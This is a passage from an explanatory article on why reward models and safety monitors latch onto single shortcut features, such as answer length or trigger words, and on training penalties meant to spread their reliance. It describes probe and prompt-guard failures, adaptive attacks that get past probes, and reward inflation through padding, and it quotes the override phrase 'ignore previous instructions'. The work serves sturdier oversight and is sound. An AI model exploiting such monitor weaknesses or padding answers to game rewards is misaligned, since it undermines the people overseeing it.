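# Training reward models and monitors to rely on many features instead of one

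## Oversight models that rely on one feature

A reward model is a neural network that scores another AI system's answers by how much people would probably prefer them. A monitor is a classifier that flags harmful, deceptive or high-stakes behaviour in another AI system. Developers use both because people cannot read all the inputs and outputs of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Both learn from labelled examples and can do well on them by using one easy cue that stops working once the inputs change. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding a training penalty that pushes one model to use many cues, or several models to use different ones.

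For reward models, the best-known cue is length. Raters tend to pick the more detailed of two answers, and detail adds length. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of preference judgements about medical answers, found that winning answers were systematically longer than losing ones, often without being any safer. A reward model trained on such judgements can learn to score longer answers higher. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained an ordinary reward model on a public set of preference data and found a correlation of 0.533 between its scores and the length of the answers on a separate benchmark. However, the preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average, at 623 tokens (word fragments) against 707, counting the prompt. A few very long rejected answers could explain that difference.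 Longer answers on the benchmark may also differ from shorter ones in other ways, so the correlation alone doesn't show how the model uses length.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained the open language model Qwen3-8B against a length-biased reward, which doubled the model's average answer on one benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A training method that corrected for length reached comparable or better quality at 1,178 tokens, so most of the extra text was padding.

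Monitors can also rely too heavily on single words. A prompt injection is text meant to make a language model drop its instructions, typically with a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", and a prompt guard is a small classifier that screens for such text. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) gave ProtectAIv2, a leading open guard, the question "Can I ignore this warning appeared in my code?" The guard flagged it as an attack, with most of its attention weight on the word "ignore". In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) took harmless prompts containing words common in attacks and deleted those words. ProtectAIv2's false alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%. The rate fell by only 8 to 11 points for three other guards, and from 87.6% to 86.7% for a fifth, so guards differ widely in how many of their false alarms trigger words explain.

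### How reward models and monitors work

Training a reward model starts with pairs. A labeller, human or AI, sees a prompt $x$ and two answers and picks the better one, $y^+$, over the other, $y^-$. The reward model $r$ gives each answer a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for the chance that one contestant beats another, turns the difference between the two numbers into a probability:

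$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the $N$ pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^+) - r(x_i,y_i^-)\big)$$

When two answers have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer scores two points higher, the loss drops to 0.13. The loss depends only on this difference, so adding two points for extra words lowers it as much as adding two points for a correct answer.

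Developers use the finished model in two main ways, both of which Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the reward changes the language model itself. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ (the language model, seen as a rule for producing answers) that maximises

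$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A small $\beta$ makes this penalty weak.

A monitor usually runs after training, while people are using the system. It can be another language model with instructions to look for trouble, but that is expensive if it has to read every conversation. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that takes the monitored model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes anyway as it processes text, and outputs a score. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for requests to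 help with cyberattacks, and Google has put probes of this sort into its Gemini models. The simplest version multiplies the activation vector $\mathbf{x}_j$ at each token by a learned weight vector and averages over the $n$ tokens:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}_j, \qquad p = \sigma(f + b)$$

Here $b$ is a learned constant, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss $-\ell \log p - (1-\ell)\log(1-p)$, where $\ell$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. When $p$ exceeds a chosen threshold, the system can block the request or send it to a stronger classifier. As with the reward model, any property of the text that separates the two labels will lower the loss.

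### Features, shortcuts and reliance

The standard account of this problem comes from image recognition. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons were in the other two. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions varied, because it had learned to classify the objects by position instead of shape.

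A feature is a property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. In the star and moon pictures, shape is one feature, location is another, and the number of white pixels is a third, since the moons are smaller. Shape is the intended feature, the one the label is supposed to track. Location is a shortcut, which many papers call a spurious feature, because it predicts the label in training but not after the data change. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a model trained on and the inputs it gets later, such as later pictures having stars in the top left.

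Reliance is how much a model's output changes when one feature changes and the rest of the input stays fixed. It is harder to measure than it sounds. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, give the example of sentiment in a dataset where the negative texts also contain more typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores sentiment will still give the negative texts lower average scores. What one wants is the causal effect

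$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))\big]$$

where $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are versions of the same answer with and without the attribute. Reber and colleagues had a language model write the missing version. Since the rewriter also fixed typos and made other stray edits, they had it rewrite the answer a second time, back to the original attribute, and compared the two rewrites, so that most of the stray edits cancelled out. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used this procedure to compare reward models with people. The models' preferences departed from human ones by more than 50% for jargon and vagueness, and by about 15% for structured formatting. This is stronger evidence of reliance than a correlation between score and length.

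How much training can discourage a shortcut depends heavily on how closely the shortcut follows the label. When the correlation is complete, the shortcut and the intended feature agree on every training example, as location and shape do for the stars and moons, so no training image shows that location is the wrong feature to use. When the correlation is partial, some examples contradict the shortcut. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the preferred answer was the longer one in three datasets of questions about images, and found rates of 31.5%, 59.8% and 67.8%. A reward model trained on the third dataset could benefit from favoring longer answers, but about a third of the pairs would contradict that rule. In the first dataset, the same rule is wrong most of the time.

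A task is underspecified when several different rules fit the training data equally well. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of photographs in which both the bird and the blue sky behind it predict the label "bird". If both predict it equally well, the data would fit a task about skies just as well. Real reward models are underspecified too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task, varying only the random seeds, and on two preference tasks the standard deviation of their accuracy was below one percentage point. Yet two models whose seeds differed from pretraining onward picked different winners from the same 16 answers more than half the time, which ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed.

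### Three ways the inputs can change

The mildest change is in the mix of cases. The training photographs may already include cows on beaches, but far fewer than cows on grass, and a classifier that uses grass to recognize cows will become less accurate as beach pictures become more common. Moving between preference datasets has a similar effect. Li, Wen and colleagues' reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on test data from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on the other two. Part of the reason is that the models barely needed the images. Removing every image from training and testing lowered accuracy on the training dataset's own test data by only 1.2 points on average. The datasets also differ in how their makers produced the answers and labels, so the mix isn't the only cause of the drop.

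These models can also fail on new kinds of input. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token on the scan, and to use that hospital's rate of pneumonia. Google's probes that were trained on short prompts did badly on very long ones. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe probes that were over 98% accurate on familiar data but caught at most 31% of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar collection. False alarms can rise as well. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence behind research on misaligned AI, reports that probes for deception often flag harmless sarcasm and lines that a model is merely reciting.

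The third change comes from an optimiser that searches for inputs with good scores. Suppose one answer in a hundred has a quirk that makes its reward far too high. This barely matters on an ordinary test set. Under best-of-64 selection, however, there is a $1 - 0.99^{64}$, or about 47%, chance that the candidates include at least one such answer, and if they do, the selection rule will pick one.

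Reinforcement learning goes further, because it changes which answers the language model writes in the first place. At the optimum of the objective above, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write it out, the probability of an answer is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

If two answers are equally good but one scores half a point higher for being longer, training with $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by $e^{5}$, or about 148. The reward model then scores a set of answers that its own errors helped shape.

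Reward models typically come under optimisation pressure because selection and training maximise their scores. A monitor comes under the same pressure when attackers rewrite their prompts until one gets through, or when developers train a model against the monitor's verdicts, but not when it only watches ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues tested such adaptive attacks separately from long prompts, and found that better probe designs helped with long prompts but did not significantly reduce the success of the attacks.

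### Spreading reliance, or training several models

One strategy is to make a single model rely on more features. Geirhos and colleagues note that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, a tendency related to simplicity bias, and that a modified loss can force it to use all the available information. A penalty might discourage a model from depending too heavily on any one part of its input. Li and Liu got a result that looks similar by changing the training data. They fed their own guard model every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, collected the tokens it flagged, and added 1,000 harmless examples containing them to the training set. On the "ignore this warning" question, the retrained guard's attention covered the whole sentence, though attention is only a rough sign of reliance. The method works because a single word is never an attack,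 so the researchers knew the right label for each token without checking, and few other shortcuts are so easy to list.

The other strategy is to train several models that rely on different features. Developers can then combine their scores, for example with a mean or median, in the hope that an error in one model will not appear in the rest. A random ensemble, whose models differ only in their random seeds, may not be diverse enough for this. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles beat single reward models but still failed where every member made the same mistake. Teney and colleagues added a diversity penalty, a training term that penalizes similarity between models, and then chose one model instead of combining them. That choice requires information that the training data don't contain, such as a small labelled set from the new conditions.

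Neither relying on one feature nor spreading reliance across several guarantees that a model will use the right feature. Suppose a reward model adds up quality and length with weights $a$ and $b$, where $a + b = 1$, and the preferred answer in every training pair is one unit higher on both. Its score is then higher by $a + b = 1$ whatever the weights, so the Bradley-Terry loss is the same for all of them. If the better answer in a new pair is one unit higher in quality but one unit shorter, its lead in score becomes $a - b$. This is 1 for a model that uses only quality, $-1$ for one that uses only length, and 0 for one that weights them equally. The equally weighted model therefore scores the two answers the same, while the length-only model prefers the worse one.

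Using more features helps when the mix of cases changes, as long as most of them are not shortcuts that fail together. If ten features carry equal weight and only length reverses, the better answer still leads by 0.8 points. But an optimiser can still raise the score by adding length, because each extra unit adds a tenth of a point. Twenty extra units add two points, twice what an answer gets for being one unit better on all ten features.

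Removing a known shortcut does not by itself make a model rely on the intended feature. Amazon built a tool to rank job applicants and found that it preferred men. According to Geirhos and colleagues, deleting the applicants' names did not help because the tool could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Lamparth and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised length while training a small language model against a reward model. The answers got shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy had not changed when the model was trained without the length penalty.

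## Theory of why training settles on one feature

When quality and length agree in every training pair, the Bradley-Terry loss does not depend on how a reward model divides its weight between them. Training still settles on one division, so something besides the loss must determine which. Researchers have studied this mostly with small networks and artificial data, where they know every feature because they designed the data.

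### Simplicity bias

Most neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step takes a small random batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Networks trained this way tend to learn simple functions, and researchers at first welcomed this simplicity bias as a reason why large networks do well on new data. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) defined "simple" precisely and found that the bias can be strong enough to do harm.

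They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. The decision boundary is the surface where a classifier's prediction switches from one label to the other. Suppose a feature is a single number that is at least 0.1 for every positive example and at most −0.1 for every negative one. One cut separates the two labels. If the labels instead alternate in five bands along the number line, the boundary needs four cuts, so the banded feature is more complex even though both features predict the label perfectly.

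Shah and colleagues then built an image dataset on the same plan, called MNIST-CIFAR, by combining MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Every image in one class is a zero stacked on a car, and every image in the other is a one stacked on a truck. Either half is enough to determine the label, but the digits are much easier to tell apart. They trained four standard image networks on 50,000 of these images. To measure how much the networks relied on each half, they replaced that half of each test image with the same half of a randomly drawn image. Replacing the vehicles left the outputs essentially unchanged, while replacing the digits made them unrelated to the label.

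The networks were able to learn the vehicles. One of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when given only the vehicle halves. The digits allow 100%, but an experiment with synthetic data suggests that networks don't simply pick the better predictor. The data combined a noisy one-cut feature, which allows at most 95% accuracy, with several seven-band features that each predict every label. Small networks reached 100% test accuracy when the noisy feature was missing. When it was present, they used only that feature, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%. An ensemble of several independently trained networks didn't use the seven-band features either.

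The meaning of "simple" is less clear outside such datasets. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, notes that linear pieces are hard to count for anything but toy data, and lists other definitions, including ones based on frequency, parameter count and description length. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) instead calls a network simple if its output depends on only a few directions in the input, and reports that networks trained on real photographs fit this description. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) reports exceptions to the preference for simple features, in which networks did not settle for an available linear boundary. Whether they did depended on the direction in which the linear feature lay in the input. Nobody can count the linear pieces that "helpful" or "deceptive" would need, so the definition based on linear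 pieces can't predict which feature a reward model or monitor will pick.

### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is a mechanism that could produce simplicity bias. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term, and *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) developed a fuller theory.

Take a linear classifier with score $f = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x}$ and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. The margin $m = yf$ is positive when the classifier is right and grows with its confidence. The cross-entropy loss on one example is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and gradient descent changes the weight on feature $j$ in proportion to

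$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w_j} = \sigma(-m)\, y\, x_j$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is 0.5 at the start, when the margin is zero. It drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and to 0.007 at a margin of 5. The same factor scales the updates for every feature in the example, so once one feature has produced a large margin, the updates for all the others shrink too, even if the model has hardly begun to use them. The Bradley-Terry loss has the same form, with the difference between the two answers' scores as the margin.

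Suppose the classifier sees $\mathbf{x} = (3y, y)$. Both features reveal the label perfectly, but the first is three times as large. Every training example has $y\mathbf{x} = (3, 1)$, so every gradient step points in the direction $(3, 1)$. Starting from zero, the weights therefore stay proportional to $(3, 1)$ throughout training. Write them as $\mathbf{w} = c\,(3, 1)$. The margin is then

$$m = 3 \cdot 3c + 1 \cdot c = 9c + c = 10c$$

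and the first feature supplies nine tenths of it. The split is nine to one because the size of a feature counts twice, once in how fast its weight grows and once in how much that weight adds to the score.

If the first feature flips after training, the inputs become $(-3y, y)$ and the margin becomes $-9c + c = -8c$, so every prediction is wrong. If only the second feature flips, the margin is $8c$ and every prediction is still right. Longer training raises $c$ but doesn't change the ratio between the two weights, so it only makes the classifier more confident.

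The weaker feature also develops slowly in this example. With very small steps, its weight grows at the rate $\sigma(-m)$. If it were the only feature, its weight would reach 1 after $e \approx 2.7$ units of training time. With the stronger feature present, this takes about 2,204 units, roughly 800 times as long, because the stronger feature helps raise the margin $m$ toward 10, which shrinks $\sigma(-m)$.

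Pezeshki and colleagues made the idea precise for wide networks. If $s_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the training data and $z_j^*$ is the trained network's response to feature $j$, then feature $i$ starves feature $j$ when

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

In words, making one feature stronger makes the network respond less to the other. They proved this for two features of unequal strength in a two-class task. The proof treats the network as linear in its weights, an approximation that becomes accurate as networks get very wide. It also assumes that the features overlap only slightly, with each belonging mainly to its own group of examples, so it doesn't cover completely correlated features like the two properties in the $(3y, y)$ data. The proof defines features as the main directions of variation in the data, and these data have only one, $(3, 1)$, so the two properties would count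 as a single feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) adds that "strength" conflates how well a feature predicts the label with how easily a network can use it.

A small experiment suggests that the mechanism also operates when these assumptions don't hold. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden units on two interlocking clouds of points. When no straight line could separate the clouds, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. They then shifted the points just enough for a straight line to fit between the clouds, and the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, other optimisers and the usual regularisers did not restore the curved boundary.

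Starvation does no harm if the dominant feature keeps working, and it may even stop a network from fitting noise, but it becomes a problem if that feature later fails. Pezeshki and colleagues retell a thought experiment about a chess book that marks the best moves with red arrows. A network can fit the book by learning the arrows, and then has no error left to learn chess from. They see stopping there as the mistake, because the book also contains the information needed to learn chess. They therefore propose spectral decoupling, a penalty on large outputs.

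### When some examples contradict the shortcut

Real datasets usually contain exceptions to a shortcut, but these may not stop a model from relying on it. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a close relative of the $(3y, y)$ problem. Each input had an intended feature that always agreed with the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with it 90% of the time, and 298 coordinates of pure noise. A linear model fitted all 1,000 of its training examples. On new data where the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, the model's accuracy was below 40%, worse than guessing.

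The model had used the shortcut for most of the training set and memorised the exceptions from their noise. A known property of gradient descent explains this. When a linear model can separate the classes, the direction of its weights converges to that of the max-margin solution, which has the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A large shortcut feature needs only a small weight to reach that margin. In the $(3y, y)$ problem, the max-margin weights are $(0.3, 0.1)$, with a squared length of 0.1, whereas using the second feature alone requires weights of $(0, 1)$, with a squared length of 1.

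Puli and colleagues proposed losses that push all margins towards the same value. Ignoring noise, an example that fits the shortcut has margin $w_y + B w_z$ and an exception has margin $w_y - B w_z$, where $w_y$ and $w_z$ are the weights on the intended feature and the shortcut, and $B$ is the shortcut's size. The two margins are equal only if $w_z = 0$. Puli and colleagues also proved that, with more examples than dimensions, a linear model with equal margins must rely on the intended feature alone. The result requires at least some exceptions to the shortcut. The $(3y, y)$ data has none, so every example has margin $3w_1 + w_2$ and requiring equal margins does not restrict the weights. The result also requires an intended feature that always matches the label, which is rare in preference data because raters disagree.

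More data or more training can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut when the data includes exceptions to it. In simulations for *Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (2026), longer training reduced reliance on the shortcut at correlations of 0.95 or below, but increased it at a correlation of 1. However, Puli and colleagues' model kept relying on the shortcut for 50,000 passes through the data at a correlation of 0.9, probably because it could memorise the exceptions instead.

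Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to estimate how much data a model needs. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of the training labels. The expected length, leaving out a part that is the same for all rules, is

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits needed to describe a rule $p$, $N$ is the number of examples, and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. A complex intended feature beats a simple shortcut once

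$$N > \frac{L_{\text{intended}} - L_{\text{shortcut}}}{D_{\text{shortcut}} - D_{\text{intended}}}$$

If the intended rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a simpler rule but saves 0.1 bits per example, the theory predicts that the model will switch to it at 10,000 examples. If the features are completely correlated, the intended rule saves nothing, so the model never switches, however much data it sees. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured digits changed features in the order the theory predicted. The theory also implies that, with enough data, a model may move from the intended feature to a complicated cue that predicts slightly better in training but fails elsewhere.

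### A proof for the XOR problem

These results either simplify the network until it is linear or describe an idealised learner. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an actual nonlinear network from its random starting weights to the end of training. Each input is a list of $d$ values, all $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two values, $y = -x_1 x_2$, which is $+1$ when they differ. Neither $x_1$ nor $x_2$ predicts the label by itself, so the network has to combine them. The shortcut is the third value, $x_3$, which equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

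The network has two layers of weights, and SGD trains both together on fresh examples at every step. The proof requires a small learning rate, small initial weights, large batches and a network that is neither too narrow nor too wide. Its most restrictive assumption is that the share of exceptions, $\lambda$, is much smaller than $1/\log d$, so it approaches zero as the inputs get longer.

Under these conditions, and for some large constant $C$, the theorem states that with probability at least $1 - d^{-C}$ the trained network's accuracy is

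$$\text{at least } 1 - d^{-C} \text{ where } x_3 = y, \qquad \text{at most } d^{-C} \text{ where } x_3 = -y$$

For long inputs, the network is almost always right when the shortcut agrees with the label and almost always wrong when it doesn't. This holds after roughly as much training as the same kind of network needs to learn XOR without the shortcut, so the shortcut is what prevents the network from learning XOR.

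In the proof, each hidden unit's weight on $x_3$ first takes on the same sign as the unit's output weight. These shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights that detect XOR can grow at a similar rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Soon the shortcut determines nearly every prediction, and the margins on ordinary examples are large. As those margins increase, the updates to the XOR weights shrink exponentially. This resembles gradient starvation, but the proof does not approximate the network as linear.

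The theorem covers a fixed amount of training and doesn't say that the network would never learn XOR later. When $\lambda$ is a constant such as one in ten, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only simulations and a simplified calculation for a single hidden unit. In the simulations, some units did learn XOR if there were enough exceptions, while other units kept the shortcut. In the calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate

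$$R(\lambda) = 2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

which is 0.40 when 10% of examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, and approaches zero as they disappear. The proof also leaves out deeper networks, repeated passes over the same data, inputs that aren't binary, and tasks with more than one shortcut. Real reward models and monitors usually involve all of these.

### Why training data cannot identify the intended feature

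A better training method might overcome starvation and make a model learn both features. It would still have to decide between them when they disagree. The $(3y, y)$ training data contain only two distinct inputs, $(3, 1)$ with label $+1$ and $(-3, -1)$ with label $-1$. Inputs on which the features disagree have different correct labels depending on which feature people had in mind:

| New input | Label if the first feature is intended | Label if the second feature is intended |
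|---|---|---|
| $(3, -1)$ | $+1$ | $-1$ |
| $(-3, 1)$ | $-1$ | $+1$ |

Each prediction a classifier makes for these inputs is right in one column and wrong in the other. If the two inputs are equally common, the classifier's accuracies in the two columns add up to 100%, so at least one is 50% or less. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) proves this for features of any size and describes the result as folklore in the field.

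This limits every penalty that uses only the training data. Such a penalty scores each candidate model using only the model and the training examples. The examples are the same whichever feature is intended, so the scores are the same and training picks the same model. The penalty can change which model that is, for instance by making the second feature dominate, but this is right only if the second feature happens to be the intended one. Unlabelled inputs such as $(3, -1)$ show that the features can disagree, but not which one to follow. Even in a deliberately diverse set of models, every model can provably fail.

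The problem persists when the correlation is partial. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) describes digits from two equally large sources, whose shape matches the label 75% of the time overall and whose colour matches it 85% of the time. In one version, shape is the intended feature and matches 75% of the time in both sources, while colour matches 80% of the time in one source and 90% in the other. In the second version, colour is the intended feature and matches 85% of the time in both sources, while shape matches 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other. Pooling the sources makes the two versions statistically identical. Lin and colleagues proved that a similar alternative exists for any pooled dataset in a broad class.

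They also trained models on both versions and tested them on data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Knows the source of each example | Test accuracy, shape intended | Test accuracy, colour intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased model gets wrong. EIIL uses an ordinary model to infer which examples belong together, then looks for a feature that works in every group. It treats the feature an ordinary model prefers as the shortcut, so it succeeds on the version where shape is the intended feature but fails when the preferred feature is the intended one. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for a rule that is optimal in each source separately. It was the only one of the four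 methods to do well on both versions, and the only one given the source labels.

### Information that would settle it

The most direct solution is to label examples from the new conditions. In the $(3y, y)$ problem, a single correct label for $(3, -1)$ is enough. With noisy labels or more features, a developer needs more labeled examples, but may need them only to choose among finished models. Teney and colleagues point out that this requires less than methods that need extra information about every training example.

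Data from several environments, such as different hospitals or groups of raters, can also identify the intended feature if its relationship with the label stays the same while the shortcut's changes. If all groups of raters prefer longer answers to the same degree, adding more groups won't reveal that length is a shortcut. The environments don't always have to be labeled. Lin and colleagues inferred them from information such as the time or place of each observation, and worked out when this information is enough.

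In an intervention, a developer changes one feature, holds the rest fixed and collects a new label. For example, the developer could pad an answer without adding any content and ask raters whether it got better. The raters' answers show whether a reward model ought to rely on length, while scoring the padded answer with the model shows only whether it does.

Finally, the developer may know which feature is wrong, as Li and Liu knew that the word "ignore" is not an attack by itself. Many training methods rely on a more general assumption, for example that shortcuts are easier to learn than intended features. This assumption is also prior knowledge, though it often goes unstated, and these methods will work only where it is true.

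### What carries over to large pretrained models

The linear theory fits the simplest probes almost exactly. Such a probe trains like the classifier in the $(3y, y)$ example, except that its features are directions in the language model's activations, which stay fixed. If harmful and harmless training prompts differ by a large amount along a direction for writing style and by a small amount along one for intent, gradient descent will make the probe rely mostly on style. The split between features also depends on how the developer scales the activations. Rescaling $(3y, y)$ to $(y, y)$ changes the split from 9:1 to 1:1.

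The theory fits reward models less closely because developers usually start from a pretrained network and adjust all of it. Marty and colleagues note that how long a description each rule needs depends on what the learner already knows. After pretraining, a feature such as politeness may be as easy to use as response length, even though it would be very complex for a network that starts from random weights. Pretraining can also supply some of the information about what people mean by a good answer that the preference data lack. The identification argument still applies to those data. A pretrained model may nevertheless lean towards the intended feature, but none of these proofs establishes how often that happens.

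Architecture also matters. Paren trained plain multilayer networks and transformers, the type of network behind language models, on the same artificial features. The transformers were less affected by noise but had more trouble learning complex features, which suggests a stronger simplicity bias. The comparison is confounded because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a theorem about a plain two-layer network applies to transformers.

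Some researchers have turned the theory into practical tools. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) derives a measure of how available a feature is to a network from the same wide-network approximation that Pezeshki and colleagues used. The measure rose as the shortcut's correlation with the label increased, but when there were several shortcuts, it could not detect one that the network learned later than another. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) applies the idea to language models by finding the training examples whose loss stays high and repeating or rephrasing them. This lowered the loss on held-out text, but it doesn't show that the models relied less on shortcuts. To test that, researchers have to remove a shortcut's correlation with the label and check whether the model stays accurate.

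## Planted-shortcut experiments on spreading one model's reliance

In a planted-shortcut experiment, researchers add a shortcut to the training data, such as a grey patch whose shade matches the label. They then break the match in the test data and measure how far accuracy falls. Researchers have used such experiments to test many penalties meant to make one model use more features. Most of these penalties are also simple enough that we can work out their effects on the $(3y, y)$ data, where ordinary training splits the margin 9:1 between the two features.

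### Squared weights and dropout

Weight decay adds the squared weights to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j w_j^2$$

Weight decay penalises squared weights, so one large weight adds more to the penalty than several small ones with the same sum. If ten features all equal the label, a model can reach a margin of 1 by giving one of them a weight of 1 or each a weight of 0.1. The squares add up to 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so weight decay favours the even spread. But it favours an even spread only when the features are the same size. On the $(3y, y)$ data, the weights with the smallest sum of squares for any margin are proportional to $(3, 1)$, as in ordinary training, so the split stays at 9:1.

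Dropout deletes parts of the network's input or hidden layers at random during training. At each step it sets each value to zero with probability $p$ and multiplies the others by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the average the same. For a linear model that aims for a margin of 1 under squared error, the average loss on one example is

$$(1-m)^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j (w_j x_j)^2$$

The penalty now applies to each feature's contribution to the score, $w_j x_j$, so larger features no longer have an advantage. With dropout on the inputs, the two features in the $(3y, y)$ data contribute equally. If the first feature reverses after training, the contributions cancel and the model's accuracy falls to chance, whereas the model with the 9:1 split gets every example wrong.

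This protection weakens when a shortcut occupies many inputs. Suppose 30 inputs carry the shortcut, one carries the intended feature, and all 31 have the same size. Dropout treats them alike, so the shortcut supplies 30/31 of the score. The model then relies mostly on one feature, even though its weight is spread over many inputs. Many real shortcuts also occupy many inputs. The background of a photograph covers thousands of pixels, and a writing style affects most words of a text.

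### Training against the worst deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers against the most damaging deletions instead of random ones. One of their applications was spam filtering, where a word such as "hurricane" may predict spam in the training data and be missing from later messages. Their method minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\mathbf{w}\|^2 + C\sum_i \max_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i}\Big[1 - y_i\,\mathbf{w}^\top\big(\mathbf{x}_i \circ (1-\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i)\big)\Big]_+$$

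Here $\boldsymbol{\alpha}_i$ marks $K$ features of example $i$ for deletion, $\circ$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and $[z]_+$ is $z$ when positive and 0 otherwise. The constant $C$ sets how much the loss counts relative to the size of the weights. For a linear classifier, the worst deletion removes the $K$ features with the largest contributions $y_i w_j x_{ij}$, so the problem becomes a quadratic program that standard software can solve.

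On the $(3y, y)$ data with $K = 1$, the margin after the worst deletion is the smaller of $3w_1$ and $w_2$. The smallest weights that keep it at 1 are $(1/3, 1)$, so each feature contributes 1 to the full margin. Deleting either feature leaves a margin of 1, but reversing the sign of one leaves a margin of 0, so the guarantee covers shortcuts that disappear but not those that reverse.

Globerson and Roweis compared their method with a support vector machine, which minimises the same loss without the deletions. They used small training sets, for example 50 emails. On a public spam collection, their method made fewer errors even when they deleted nothing. On mail from one author's inbox, represented by 185 terms, it did better until they had deleted about 20 terms, after which neither classifier did better than always guessing the more common class. It also lost less accuracy than the support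 vector machine on handwritten digits with up to 150 of their 784 pixels missing.

In the digit tests, $K$ was chosen on held-out images with as many deleted pixels as the test images. A developer who doesn't know how the inputs will change can't do this. The method also doesn't cover spammers who add words typical of honest mail, because it only models features going to zero.

### Penalties on input gradients and attributions

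An input gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each input changes slightly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised this gradient on inputs that a person had marked as irrelevant. Leaving out a standard weight decay term, their loss is

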